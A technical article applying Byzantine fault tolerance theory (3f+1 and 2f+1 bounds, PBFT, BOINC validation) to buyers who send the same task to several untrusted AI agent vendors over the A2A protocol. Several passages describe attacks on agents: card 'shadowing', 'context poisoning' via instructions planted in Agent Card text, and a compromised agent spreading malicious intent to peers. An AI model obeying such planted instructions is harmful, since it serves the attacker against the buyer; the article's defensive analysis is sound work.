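# Byzantine fault tolerance bounds applied to pools of untrusted AI agent vendors

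## One buyer, several AI vendors, and the ways a vendor can fail

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to keep producing a reliable common result while some of them misbehave in arbitrary ways. The faulty computers may stop responding, send false data, send conflicting data to different recipients, or work together against the rest. Researchers in distributed computing have proved exact bounds on how many computers a group needs to tolerate a given number of faulty ones. Under the best-known bound, reaching agreement requires more than three times as many computers as there are faulty ones, so a group needs four computers to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two.

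Buyers of AI work face what looks like the same problem. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases or web browsers. Many firms, here called vendors, sell their agents' work but keep the inner workings private. The buyer (the "client" in distributed computing) sends out the task and uses the answer. A buyer who cannot inspect any vendor can still give the same task to several and compare their answers. The buyer may then be able to use the known bounds to decide how many vendors to hire, but this depends on whether AI vendors fail in the ways the proofs allow for.

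Suppose that a company receives this notice under a supply contract:

> Delivery was on 27 February 2026 and acceptance on 3 March 2026. EUR 48,000 is due thirty days after acceptance, provided that the supplier has submitted proof of insurance.

The company wants the payment date, the amount and any conditions. A careful reader would answer 2 April 2026, 48,000 euros, and proof of insurance. The company sends the notice to four vendors, A to D, with the same instruction, and sees only what they return.

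### How the request travels

Such a request can use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents from different makers. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation in August. As of November 2026, the stable version is 1.0.1, and 1.1 is a release candidate.

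The buyer's software first fetches the vendor's Agent Card from a fixed address on the vendor's web domain. The card is a JSON document, which is plain text organized into named fields. It gives the agent's name and provider, the addresses where it takes requests, the ways a client must log in, and a list of skills. The vendor writes all of this itself. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists the skills among the protocol's open gaps because they consist of names, tags and examples with no fixed meaning, so the client has to judge whether "document extraction" covers a contract notice. There is also no standard registry for looking up vendors.

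Next the buyer's software sends a message with the instruction and the notice. The vendor may reply at once or open a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and status. The status normally starts at "submitted", moves to "working", and ends at "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". It can also pause at "input required" if the agent has a question, such as which of two dates the buyer cares about. The vendor delivers the result as an artifact with one or more parts, which hold text, a file, a link or structured data.

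A buyer can ask for a particular format. In an example from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client asks for its open IT tickets and attaches a schema, which lists the fields it expects and their types. The artifact comes back with exactly those fields, a ticket number and a description. A schema for the notice would have fields for the date, the amount and the conditions. It could largely standardize the format of the date and the amount, but the conditions field would still hold a sentence, and two vendors will seldom write the same one.

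Everything else is hidden by design. Under "opaque execution", one of the specification's guiding principles, agents work together without sharing their plans, their memory or how they use their tools.

### What the buyer can authenticate

Version 1.0 offers two ways to check a vendor's identity. When the buyer's software connects, it should verify the server's TLS certificate, as a web browser does, which ties the connection to a domain name. The vendor may also sign its Agent Card. It leaves out the signature field, puts the rest of the card into a canonical form (fields in a set order, no extra spaces, one way of writing each number) and signs the resulting text. The buyer's software repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the vendor's public key. The check fails if even one letter of an address has been changed.

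Signing an agent's card guards against a known attack called "shadowing", which Ghumare describes, drawing on the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that the work goes to the attacker. However, signing is optional, so a card may lack this protection.

Accounts differ on how much a signed card establishes. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare writes that the signature protects the card's integrity, and that the buyer must decide separately whether the organisation behind the key deserves the work. Ghumare's more cautious reading is safer for a buyer, because a valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved the card but is no evidence that the holder is competent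 or honest, or that two vendors are independent. The card has fields for the provider and the agent's version but not for the underlying language model, so vendors A and B may both have valid signatures and resell the same model. They would then share a fault domain, the set of vendors that one underlying failure can affect.

A vendor's answer gets less protection than its agent card. In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the artifact that carries the answer has fields for an identifier, a name, a description, its parts, free-form metadata and a list of extensions, but none for a signature. The buyer knows which server is sending the artifact while the connection is open. A saved copy can't prove to anyone else which vendor sent it, unless the vendor and buyer have agreed on an extension that adds a signature.

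A buyer may also find it hard to tell what an answer is based on. Eon runs an assistant that passes questions to outside agents. Some of those agents may come from customers' own teams, and Eon will never see their source code. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon's Rachel Neriya Schifter complains that A2A "doesn't carry enough provenance for a second person to check the answer". Eon wrote an extension to add the missing provenance. It still runs version 0.3 of A2A, but artifacts in version 1.0 have no dedicated provenance field either. An artifact can contain "2 April 2026" without showing which words of the notice the date was based on.

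### Four replies, and the terms for comparing them

Suppose that the company has the following in hand at the end of the day.

| Vendor | Payment date | Amount | Conditions | Task status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 April 2026 | EUR 48,000 | Supplier must have lodged proof of insurance | completed |
| B | 02/04/2026 | 48.000,00 € | Only with proof of insurance on file | completed |
| C | 29 March 2026 | EUR 48,000 | Proof of insurance from the supplier | completed |
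| D | – | – | – | working |

Vendor C has counted the thirty days from delivery instead of acceptance. The replies from A and B mean the same thing, although none of their entries match as text and an American reader would read B's date as 4 February. Before the company can count A and B as a match, it has to convert both replies into its own canonical form, a fixed format in which answers with the same meaning look the same. The canonical form that A2A prescribes for cards would not help, because it standardizes the order of fields and the spacing but doesn't change the words inside the fields.

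Each vendor in the table is a replica, one of several participants that receive the same job so that the buyer can tolerate some failures. The number of replicas is *n*, here four. The largest number of replicas that the buyer assumes to be faulty is *f*. The buyer chooses *f* beforehand rather than measuring it, and every guarantee depends on it. If the company had assumed at most one faulty vendor and counted both C's error and D's silence as faults, the assumption would already have failed on this notice.

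The quorum is the number of matching replies that the buyer requires before it accepts a result. With a quorum of two, the company accepts 2 April because A and B both gave that date. With a quorum of three, it waits for D. If D then replies with 29 March, each date has two votes and neither can reach three. With a quorum of two, the result then depends on which date received its second vote first.

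That matters most when more than one party acts on the replies. Say that the company's accounts department and its bank each collect answers, and each stops at two that match. Accounts hears first from A and B, the bank first from C and D. One books the payment for 2 April and the other sends the money on 29 March. This is a failure of agreement, the property that no two correct participants settle on different results, and it has happened without a single lie. ("Correct", in distributed computing, means only that a participant follows the protocol.)

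Validity ties the agreed result to what the correct participants put in. In a common version, if all correct participants start from the same value, they may settle only on that value. The rule excludes a useless scheme that always settles on 1 January, and it stops one liar from overturning a date that all the others share. If every correct participant starts from 29 March, the result must be 29 March, even if the true date is different. Validity therefore doesn't guarantee that the result is true, although the name may suggest it does and a buyer of AI work would most want that guarantee.

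Liveness is the property that the parties eventually reach a result. If a company requires matching replies from all four of its vendors, any single vendor can prevent it from reaching one.

The last term is equivocation, which means telling different participants different things. Vendor A might send 2 April to the accounts department and 29 March to the bank. The A2A specification forbids something close to this. When several clients follow the same task, the server must send all of them the same events in the same order. But a vendor can break this rule, and the recipients will discover the breach only if they compare what they received. Even then, because the artifacts are unsigned, an auditor cannot tell whether the vendor sent two versions or one of the recipients changed its copy. A single buyer who collects all the replies and decides alone does not have this problem, because equivocation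 requires at least two recipients.

### Crashed, dishonest and sloppy vendors

Vendor D may have crashed. In the classical classification of faults, a crash is the mildest: the replica works properly up to some moment and sends nothing afterwards. A crash is hard to recognise because a task that stays at "working" looks the same whether the vendor's machines have died or the agent is slow. If the buyer has asked for a notification when the task ends, the specification requires the vendor's server to try to send it at least once but lets it give up after repeated failures, so a missing notification may be due to a network fault. The buyer can query the task again, but it eventually has to set a deadline and treat any later response as a failure. A task marked "rejected" is easier to handle because the buyer can turn to another vendor at once.

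Byzantine faults include any misbehaviour, so the term covers both dishonest and compromised vendors. A dishonest vendor cheats by choice, for example by billing for work it skipped or taking money from the supplier to bring the payment date forward. A compromised vendor is an honest firm whose agent an attacker controls. The theory treats both alike, and its proofs must show that the guarantee holds even if the faulty replicas coordinate and take the most damaging action available at every step.

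The proofs require that no more than *f* replicas are faulty, and this limit is harder to guarantee among agents than among ordinary servers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a case in which one compromised agent in a company's pipeline passes malicious intent to its peers until the whole network is compromised. Ghumare describes a related trick, "context poisoning", in which the text of an Agent Card contains instructions aimed at the language model that reads it. The classical proofs assume that a correct replica stays correct after reading a message from a faulty one, which is not guaranteed for agents that read each other's text. Vendors that never exchange messages are less exposed, although the buyer's own software still reads everything they send.

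Vendor C is merely sloppy. It accepted the task, did the work and returned an artifact in the right format but with the wrong date. It would have returned the same artifact to anyone who asked. The task's status is still "completed", which the specification defines as having finished successfully.

One could treat class C as correct, since it followed the protocol. The theorems then apply but guarantee little of what the company wants, because a wrong date can satisfy agreement and validity as well as a right one. Or one could treat class C as Byzantine, since arbitrary misbehaviour includes honest mistakes. This is formally sound, because a scheme that withstands any behaviour withstands a miscount of thirty days. But it is wasteful, since the company would be hiring extra vendors to guard against equivocation and collusion that a sloppy vendor never attempts. The more serious problem is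 that it assumes a fixed limit, *f*, on the number of faulty vendors. Such a limit is plausible when faults come from break-ins and breakdowns that affect one firm at a time, but misreadings depend on the notice. An easy notice may mislead no vendors, while one that mentions delivery and acceptance together may mislead three out of four, especially if they all run on one model. At worst *f* equals *n*, and no number of vendors is enough. When several vendors that follow the protocol give the same wrong answer, the error is coherent, and a buyer who counts matching replies will mistake it for a success.

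Differences between replies are also hard to interpret. In classical replication, every replica usually runs the same deterministic program, so the same input always produces the same output and a reply that differs from the rest is evidence of a fault. But two AI vendors can give different replies and both be right. In Schifter's account, "active customer" can legitimately mean different things to different teams at Eon's customers. Similarly, a payment date in the notice may be the last day to send the money or the day by which it must arrive.

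The company cannot tell from the table which kind of vendor C is, because a bribed vendor would have returned the same date, 29 March. The categories are based on causes, but the buyer sees only replies, so its rule must work for a mix of vendor types it cannot tell apart. How many vendors does it need to guarantee that everyone has the same date, that the date is right, or that a date arrives at all?

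## The 1980 theorem that agreement needs more than three times as many replicas as faulty ones

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that when up to *f* of *n* participants may be faulty and messages carry no signatures, agreement on a value such as a date is possible if and only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. All three worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, where a team was developing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. SIFT's processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests, and its designers first assumed that a simple majority vote would be enough. Lamport recalled in a later note on the paper that people generally believed at the time that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one.

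In the 1980 paper, each participant starts with a private value, such as a clock reading, and can send messages directly to every other participant. At the end, every correct participant must hold the same list of *n* values, one per participant. A correct participant's entry must be its real value. A faulty participant's entry may be anything, as long as all the correct participants have the same entry.

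*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) reduced this problem to a single sender and retold it as a story about an army, which gave Byzantine faults their name. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. A scheme that works for one sender also solves the original problem, because the participants can run it once with each of them as the sender. Here *n* counts all participants, including the sender.

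### Why three parties cannot tolerate one liar

Suppose vendor A sends a payment date to the company's accounts department and to its bank, and each then tells the other which date it received. One of the three parties may be faulty. The table gives three possible cases.

| Faulty party | Vendor tells accounts | Vendor tells bank | Bank reports to accounts | Accounts reports to bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
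| Bank | 2 April | 2 April | 29 March | 2 April |
| Accounts | 29 March | 29 March | 29 March | 2 April |
| Vendor | 2 April | 29 March | 29 March | 2 April |

When the bank is faulty, accounts must settle on 2 April, because a correct vendor sent that date. When accounts is faulty, the bank must settle on 29 March for the same reason. If the vendor is faulty instead, it can send 2 April to accounts and 29 March to the bank, and each then relays its date to the other. Accounts receives the same messages as when the bank was faulty, so it can't tell the two cases apart and settles on 2 April again. The bank receives the same messages as when accounts was faulty, so it settles on 29 March. Accounts and the bank have both followed the rules but settled on different dates.

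Asking more questions does not help. Accounts could ask the bank to repeat everything it has heard, including what the vendor said about earlier messages, but a faulty bank can work out what an honest bank holding 29 March would reply, and send that. Pease and colleagues prove the result for any number of rounds, even infinitely many. They record everything a participant hears as chains of reports ("the bank told accounts that the vendor told the bank ..."). They then construct a full set of chains for each possible culprit and show by induction on chain length that the matching cases remain indistinguishable. Lamport and colleagues give the informal version of the proof but warn readers to be very suspicious of it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

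The impossibility result for three parties extends to larger groups. Suppose a scheme let six participants tolerate two faults. The vendor, accounts and the bank could then each run the programs of two participants. If one of the three parties were faulty, at most two programs would misbehave, so the scheme would still work and the three parties would reach agreement. Three parties cannot do this when one is faulty, so no such scheme exists for six. The same argument rules out every group of 3*f* or fewer, except the trivial group of two, in which the only receiver has nobody to disagree with.

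A company that tolerates payment dates a day apart needs as many participants as one that insists on the same day. Lamport and colleagues prove this by supposing that three generals, one of them a traitor, have a scheme that keeps loyal lieutenants' times within ten minutes of each other, and of the commander's time if he is loyal. The commander could then use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between asks the other lieutenant and copies his decision, or retreats if he has none. Two loyal lieutenants' times differ by at most ten minutes, so they cannot fall on opposite sides of the gap between 1:10 and 1:50. The scheme would therefore produce exact agreement among three generals with one traitor, which is impossible.

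### What a fourth party adds

With an auditor added, the vendor sends its date to accounts, the bank and the auditor, and each of these three passes on what it received to the other two. Each then has three reports, one direct and two relayed, and takes the majority. If there is no majority, everyone uses a default fixed in advance, such as "do not pay yet".

Suppose the vendor is correct and sends 2 April, but the bank lies. Accounts gets 2 April from the vendor and the auditor and 29 March from the bank, so it settles on 2 April. The auditor does the same. Now suppose the vendor lies, sending 2 April to accounts and the auditor but 29 March to the bank. Since there is at most one fault, the other three relay honestly, and each ends up with two reports of 2 April and one of 29 March. The bank abandons the date it heard directly, and all three agree. If the vendor sends three different dates,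 each receiver ends up with all three and uses the default.

With only three parties, each receiver has two reports and needs a rule for when they conflict. If it believes the sender, a lying vendor can make accounts and the bank settle on different dates. If it uses a default, a lying bank can make accounts reject a date that a correct vendor sent. A fourth party gives each receiver a third report, which breaks the tie.

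The general method applies this procedure recursively. To tolerate two faults, each receiver acts as a new sender and uses the method for one fault to distribute the date it heard among the participants other than the original sender, because others may distort a date that is simply relayed. Tolerating *f* faults this way takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages. Dolev and Strong proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that no method can always finish in fewer rounds, whatever information the participants exchange.

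The original method can also require up to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)...(*n* − *f* − 1) messages in the last round, which is 6 for four participants and one fault, 120 for seven and two, and 3,024 for ten and three. Dolev and Strong found methods whose message counts grow much more slowly.

All this assumes that any two participants can talk directly. If vendors can reach each other only through one platform, that platform can alter their messages, and a faulty platform can defeat the scheme by itself. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the known condition that an incomplete network must have at least 3*f* + 1 participants and stay connected when any 2*f* of them are removed.

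### Signatures help if everyone knows how long to wait

The three-party proof relies on a faulty participant's ability to misreport what another participant said. With digital signatures, a faulty participant can still lie about its own value or stay silent, but it cannot alter a correct participant's signed message without detection.

Three parties are enough to tolerate one fault if messages are signed. In the example of the vendor, accounts and the bank, a faulty vendor might sign 2 April for accounts and 29 March for the bank. When accounts and the bank exchange the signed messages, both see two dates with the vendor's signature. Only the vendor could have produced them, so both know it is faulty and apply the same default. If the vendor is correct, it signs only one date, and nobody else can forge its signature on another.

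With more faults, the timing of messages matters more. Suppose the vendor and the bank are faulty, while accounts and the auditor are correct. The vendor sends everyone a signed date of 2 April and also gives the bank a signed date of 29 March. The bank waits until the last moment, then forwards the 29 March date only to accounts. Accounts now has two dates and the auditor has one, with no time left to compare them.

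The remedy is to require more signatures each round. Whoever passes on a date adds a signature, and in round *k* a receiver accepts a new date only if it carries signatures from *k* different participants. With two faults there are three rounds. A new date needs three signatures in the third round, so at least one comes from a correct participant, which would have passed the date on to everybody when it signed. The bank can supply only two signatures, its own and the vendor's, so it has to show 29 March by round two, which leaves accounts a round to warn the auditor.

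This is the idea behind the theorem in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1983). In the version on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a sender can broadcast a value to *n* participants in *f* + 1 rounds, for any number of faults *f* below *n*. The number of words sent grows at most in proportion to *n*²*f*.

That result covers one sender's value. When every participant brings its own value and the group must respect a value that all the correct ones share, the faulty participants have to be a minority, so the bound is 2*f* + 1. To see why, suppose that two participants start from 2 April and two from 29 March, and that all four behave perfectly. If up to two may be faulty, the pair with 2 April must allow for the possibility that the other two are liars, in which case it has to settle on 2 April. The other pair reasons the same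 way about 29 March, and the four disagree. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives 2*f* + 1 as the optimum for this kind of agreement, with signatures and known delays. (A single buyer who only counts replies also needs 2*f* + 1, whether or not the vendors sign them.)

A2A's secure connections identify the sender of a message, which is all the unsigned scheme requires. But A2A's artifacts are unsigned, so vendors and buyers would have to add signatures through an extension before relying on the smaller numbers of replicas that signatures allow.

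They would also have to know how long to wait, because in every scheme so far a participant must recognise when a message is not coming. Lamport and colleagues explain that this requires a known limit on the time needed to produce and deliver a message, and clocks that differ by no more than a known amount. If no agent ever needs more than 40 minutes to produce and deliver a message, and the clocks differ by at most one minute, a receiver can stop waiting for a message with one signature after 41 minutes, and for one with two signatures after 82.

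A fixed time limit on replies suits AI agents badly, because tasks vary in how long they take. If the company sets a deadline anyway, two vendors out of four missing it is enough to break a guarantee designed for one fault, even if both are honest and would have replied correctly an hour later.

### Unknown delays bring the larger number back

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied the case in which messages eventually arrive but nobody knows how long they may take. Agreement then requires 3*f* + 1 participants again, even if they sign every message.

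Suppose accounts, the bank and the auditor each start with their own date. Accounts has 2 April and the bank has 29 March. The auditor is faulty and signs 2 April for accounts but 29 March for the bank. Messages between accounts and the bank are very slow.

Accounts hears nothing from the bank, which may have crashed. If it has, accounts and the auditor are the two correct participants and both started with 2 April, so accounts must settle on that date without waiting any longer. The bank hears nothing from accounts and must settle on 29 March for the same reason. When the delayed messages arrive, the auditor's two signed dates will show that it is faulty, but by then accounts will have booked the payment and the bank will have sent the money. Waiting longer would not have been safe either, because the messages could have been delayed even longer.

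Counting replies gives the same bound and also shows how to design a working protocol. Up to *f* of the *n* participants may never answer, so a participant that wants to be sure of finishing can wait for at most *n* − *f* replies. A quorum is any group of *n* − *f* participants. Two quorums have 2(*n* − *f*) members in total, counting shared members twice, so they must share at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* participants. If all the shared participants were faulty, they could support 2 April in one quorum and 29 March in the other. To guarantee that at least one is correct, *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, so *n* > 3*f*.

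| *n* | *f* | Replies one can wait for | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Correct members certain to be in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

With four vendors, at most one of them faulty, any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one shared member is therefore correct, and a correct vendor doesn't vote for two different results, so the two groups can't reach conflicting decisions. With three vendors, two pairs may share only one member. If that member, C, is faulty, it can support 2 April with A and 29 March with B, leaving A and B with different dates.

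With four vendors and one fault, three is the only quorum size that works. If the company accepted two matching votes, it could proceed sooner, but A and B could support one date while C and D supported the other, with no overlap between the two quorums. If it required all four, the overlap would be complete, but one silent vendor could stop everything.

The 1980 paper also uses overlapping sets, although it assumes that messages arrive almost at once. In its general method, a participant may accept a value early if more than (*n* + *f*)/2 participants support it consistently, because any two sets of that size share more than *f* members. For *n* = 3*f* + 1, the set must again have at least 2*f* + 1 members.

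### How PBFT uses quorums of 2f + 1

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced PBFT, the best-known working design built on this replica count. PBFT keeps copies of a service, such as a file system, on 3*f* + 1 servers and makes them appear to clients as a single server that handles one request at a time. The servers sign or otherwise authenticate their messages.

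Since the copies all start in the same state and run the same deterministic program, they stay identical if they process the same requests in the same order. The protocol therefore has to settle the order. One server, the primary, proposes it, and the others check the primary's messages and replace it if it appears to have failed. For *n* = 4 and *f* = 1, a request goes through these steps:

1. The client sends the request to the primary.
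2. The primary gives the request a sequence number, say 7, and announces this to the three other servers, the backups.
3. Each backup that accepts the announcement tells everybody else so in a "prepare" message. A server regards the request as prepared once it has the announcement and 2*f* = 2 matching prepare messages from different backups, its own included. Together with the primary, that makes 2*f* + 1 = 3 servers.
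4. A server with a prepared request sends everybody a "commit" message. When it has 2*f* + 1 = 3 matching commits, counting its own, it carries out the request after all those with lower numbers and replies to the client.
5. The client accepts a result once *f* + 1 = 2 servers have sent it the same one.

Suppose a faulty primary tells two backups that number 7 is a payment to the supplier but tells the third that it is a refund. The third backup needs a second prepare message for the refund, and the other two will not send one because they are correct. Only the payment can therefore become prepared as number 7. If the primary then does not send its commit message, the request stalls, and the backups eventually move to a new primary.

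The commit step protects the order of requests when the primary changes. It follows a principle that Liskov (2010) sums up in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* as "we can trust the group but not the individuals". Once a server has collected 2*f* + 1 commits, at least *f* + 1 correct servers must have prepared the request. Any later group of 2*f* + 1 must include at least one of those correct servers, so the new primary cannot assign number 7 to another request unnoticed.

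The client needs only *f* + 1 matching replies because at least one of them comes from a correct server, which replies only after the request has been through the whole protocol. The correct servers must also run the same program, so that a reply from any one of them is the right reply.

In PBFT, the correct servers never put requests in conflicting orders, however slow the network is. No deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group will always reach a decision if there is no limit of any kind on delays, so for liveness Castro and Liskov assume that delays do not keep growing too fast forever. If the network performs badly for a day, clients may wait for a day.

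Castro and Liskov built a replicated version of NFS, a common network file system, that was only 3% slower than the ordinary unreplicated one on a standard benchmark. They advise against using more than 3*f* + 1 servers for a given *f*, because additional ones increase the traffic without letting the system tolerate another fault. They also point out that a faulty server can leak any data it has access to, which matters to a company that sends its contracts to four vendors.

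Even a file system is not quite deterministic, since it records when somebody last changed a file and each server's clock gives a slightly different time. Liskov describes how Harp, an earlier replicated file system from her group, handled this. The primary worked out such details in advance and sent them to the other replicas, which used them instead of computing their own. This does no harm for a clock reading. But if AI vendors did the same with the payment date, they would all copy the primary's answer, and the company would be paying four vendors for a single reading of the notice.

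### What validity promises, and about whom

Ordinary validity applies only when all correct participants start with the same value. Any correct participant that decides on a value must then decide on that one. Suppose four vendors run an agreement protocol among themselves and one is faulty. If the three correct vendors have all miscounted and start with 29 March, a protocol that produced the true date would violate validity.

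If two of the correct vendors start with 2 April and the third with 29 March, the condition isn't met and ordinary validity doesn't restrict the outcome. The group may agree on either date, on the default, or even on a date that only the faulty vendor proposed. The correct vendors will still all hold the same result, because agreement still applies. But the rule doesn't help a buyer when correct vendors disagree, which is when the buyer most needs help. Stronger rules exist, such as one that requires a result to pass a test before the group may adopt it, but someone has to supply that test.

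Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They found this hard to formalise because it requires saying what a bad plan is, and they did not attempt it. Instead, they had the generals exchange opinions reliably and take a majority vote. A few traitors can then sway the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad".

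Letting a faulty participant decide when the honest ones are evenly split may be reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for a payment date that follows from the wording of a notice. If two honest vendors read the notice as 2 April, two read it as 29 March, and a fifth has taken a bribe, the fifth decides the vote, and one of the two dates is wrong.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" notes that a faulty radar may supply meaningless readings, and that a solution to the generals' problem can only ensure that all the processors use the same reading. The paper recommends several radars for an important measurement, but adds that the processors must still use the redundant data to produce the same output. In the company's case, a protocol of this kind can ensure that all four vendors work from the same notice, but not that they read it correctly.

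### The assumptions behind the numbers

The proofs are sound, but whether they apply to a pool of AI vendors depends on five assumptions, each of which is easier to satisfy with servers than with agents.

1. The participants have a sound limit *f* on the number of faults, though they need not know which participants are faulty. Castro and Liskov support their limit by assuming that servers fail independently, and they recommend different software, passwords and administrators to make that more plausible. A buyer of AI work would need comparable grounds for believing that at most one of its four vendors will misread a given notice.

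2. Each identity is one participant. The 1980 paper has a fixed set of processors, and the receiver of a message can always tell which of them sent it. If one firm sells under two names, or two vendors pass their work to the same subcontractor, the company counts two votes where there is only one.

3. Correct replicas compute the same result from the same input. Lamport and colleagues state this as the basis of majority voting, and PBFT requires it of every server. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, point out that the classical division into faulty and correct replicas also assumes that the correct ones apply the rules of the application properly. Vendor C, which followed the protocol and got the date wrong, breaks this assumption.

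4. A participant can tell whether two results match. PBFT compares requests by their digests, short codes computed from the text, and a difference of one character gives a different digest. The vendors' answers therefore have to be in canonical form first, and a mistake in the conversion can create a match or destroy one.

5. Correct participants execute the protocol exactly. The theorem says that a suitable procedure exists for 3*f* + 1 participants, and, as Anand and Pappas stress, it does not say that any procedure they happen to follow will work. A server runs the steps as code. A language model that reads the steps in a prompt may skip one, miscount the votes, or let another agent's message talk it out of its own, and it then counts towards *f* even if nobody has attacked it.

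## Volunteer computing and the smaller bound for a buyer who counts the answers

The 3*f* + 1 bound applies when participants have to agree with one another. A company that sends a notice to several vendors, collects the replies itself and acts on the result makes the decision alone, so it needs fewer vendors if it can trust its own software. The number depends on whether it can accept getting no answer.

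### Two conditions for a single buyer

Suppose that at most *f* of *n* vendors are faulty and every correct vendor eventually returns the right answer in a form the company can match. For the payment notice, each correct vendor returns 2 April. The company accepts a date once *q* vendors have returned it.

To rule out a wrong date, *q* must be at least *f* + 1. All *f* faulty vendors may return 29 March, but any *f* + 1 matching replies include at least one from a correct vendor.

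Faulty vendors may stay silent, so to be sure of getting a date, the company must be able to reach *q* without them. At least *n* − *f* vendors are correct, so *n* − *f* must be at least *q*.

A company that hires *f* + 1 vendors and requires them all to agree meets the first condition but not the second. It never accepts a wrong date, but one faulty vendor can leave it with no date at all. To meet both conditions, it needs 2*f* + 1 vendors and must accept a date when *f* + 1 of them give it.

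| Faults assumed (*f*) | Vendors | Matches required | Can a wrong answer get through? | Is an answer certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | No | Yes |

With *f* = 1 and two vendors, A may return 2 April and C 29 March, and the company knows only that one of them is wrong until a third vendor, B, answers. With *f* = 2 and five vendors, A and B may return 2 April and C and E 29 March, while D is slow. One of the two pairs must be faulty, which accounts for both faults, so D is correct and will eventually supply the third vote for 2 April. The company therefore doesn't need to know how long a reply can take. But if it stops waiting at a deadline, it has to count late vendors as faulty.

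A silent vendor does less harm than a wrong one, so a company can hire fewer vendors if it sets a separate limit for each kind of fault. Let *w* be the largest number of vendors that may return a wrong answer and *s* the largest number that may return nothing. The company needs *w* + 1 matching answers to be safe, and the remaining *n* − *w* − *s* vendors must be able to supply them, so *n* must be at least 2*w* + *s* + 1. The company therefore has to hire two more vendors for each wrong one it allows for, but only one more for each silent one. In the original example, C was wrong and D was silent. Four vendors and a quorum of two are enough to handle those faults, whereas a company that allowed for two arbitrary faults would have hired five.

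The larger bound comes from requiring any two quorums to share a correct member. That overlap isn't necessary if the notice has one right answer and every correct vendor returns it. Accounts and the bank could then count replies separately, and any *f* + 1 matching replies would give each of them 2 April. But this method depends on every correct vendor giving the right answer, which no agreement protocol requires of them.

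### Settling the order and doing the work

Some results depend on more than the request itself. If one department tells a payment service to pay an invoice while another tells it to cancel, the copies of the service have to agree on which request comes first.

*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider's 1990 tutorial, reviews the general method behind systems such as PBFT. It describes protocols for Byzantine faults and for "fail-stop" faults, where a failed replica halts. Once the replicas agree on the order of requests, a client that must tolerate *f* Byzantine faults needs 2*f* + 1 replicas and looks for *f* + 1 matching outputs. If the faults are fail-stop, *f* + 1 replicas are enough and the client can take the first output it receives, because a replica that is still running never produces a wrong one.

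PBFT uses the same 3*f* + 1 replicas to order requests and execute them. In *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) split these jobs between 3*f* + 1 replicas that agree on the order and 2*f* + 1 others that execute the requests. Tolerating one fault in each group takes four replicas for agreement and three for execution, and tolerating two in each takes seven and five.

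Separating the ordering of requests from their execution matters to a buyer of AI work because execution is the expensive part. Four small servers could agree on the order while the buyer pays only three vendors to carry out the requests. A buyer that sends out one self-contained task at a time, such as reading a notice, has no order to settle and needs only the three vendors.

### How BOINC checks strangers' work

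BOINC, a software platform for scientific computing on volunteers' machines, has used this kind of rule on a large scale. One of its best-known users, SETI@home, searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. The project handed out jobs with its own software before moving to BOINC in 2005 (*SETI@home*, 2025). In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) counted about 30 volunteer projects with a total of about 700,000 active devices, and described the computers as "anonymous and untrusted".

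A volunteer computing project's server is in the same position as the buyer. In the basic scheme, it sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their outputs agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third computer, and then to more if necessary, until enough results agree or it reaches a limit. For *f* = 1 this is the rule of two matches out of three, except that the server requests the third result only when the first two disagree. A buyer of AI work could do the same, but would wait longer when the first two vendors disagree.

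Each job also has a deadline, which may be a few weeks away if the work isn't urgent. When a computer misses the deadline, the server treats the result as lost and sends the job to another machine. A volunteer who never responds therefore delays the result but rarely prevents it. A company with only four vendors under contract, however, soon runs out of replacements.

The scientists who submit a job also limit how many results the server may collect without finding a match. The job fails if the server exceeds that limit. Anderson explains that this protects the project against nondeterministic jobs, where honest computers keep giving different answers.

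### Deciding what counts as a match

Honest computers running the same program can return different results because processors and math libraries round numbers differently. One machine may return 3.14159 and another 3.14160. BOINC lets each project supply a validator, a function that compares two outputs and accepts differences within a set tolerance.

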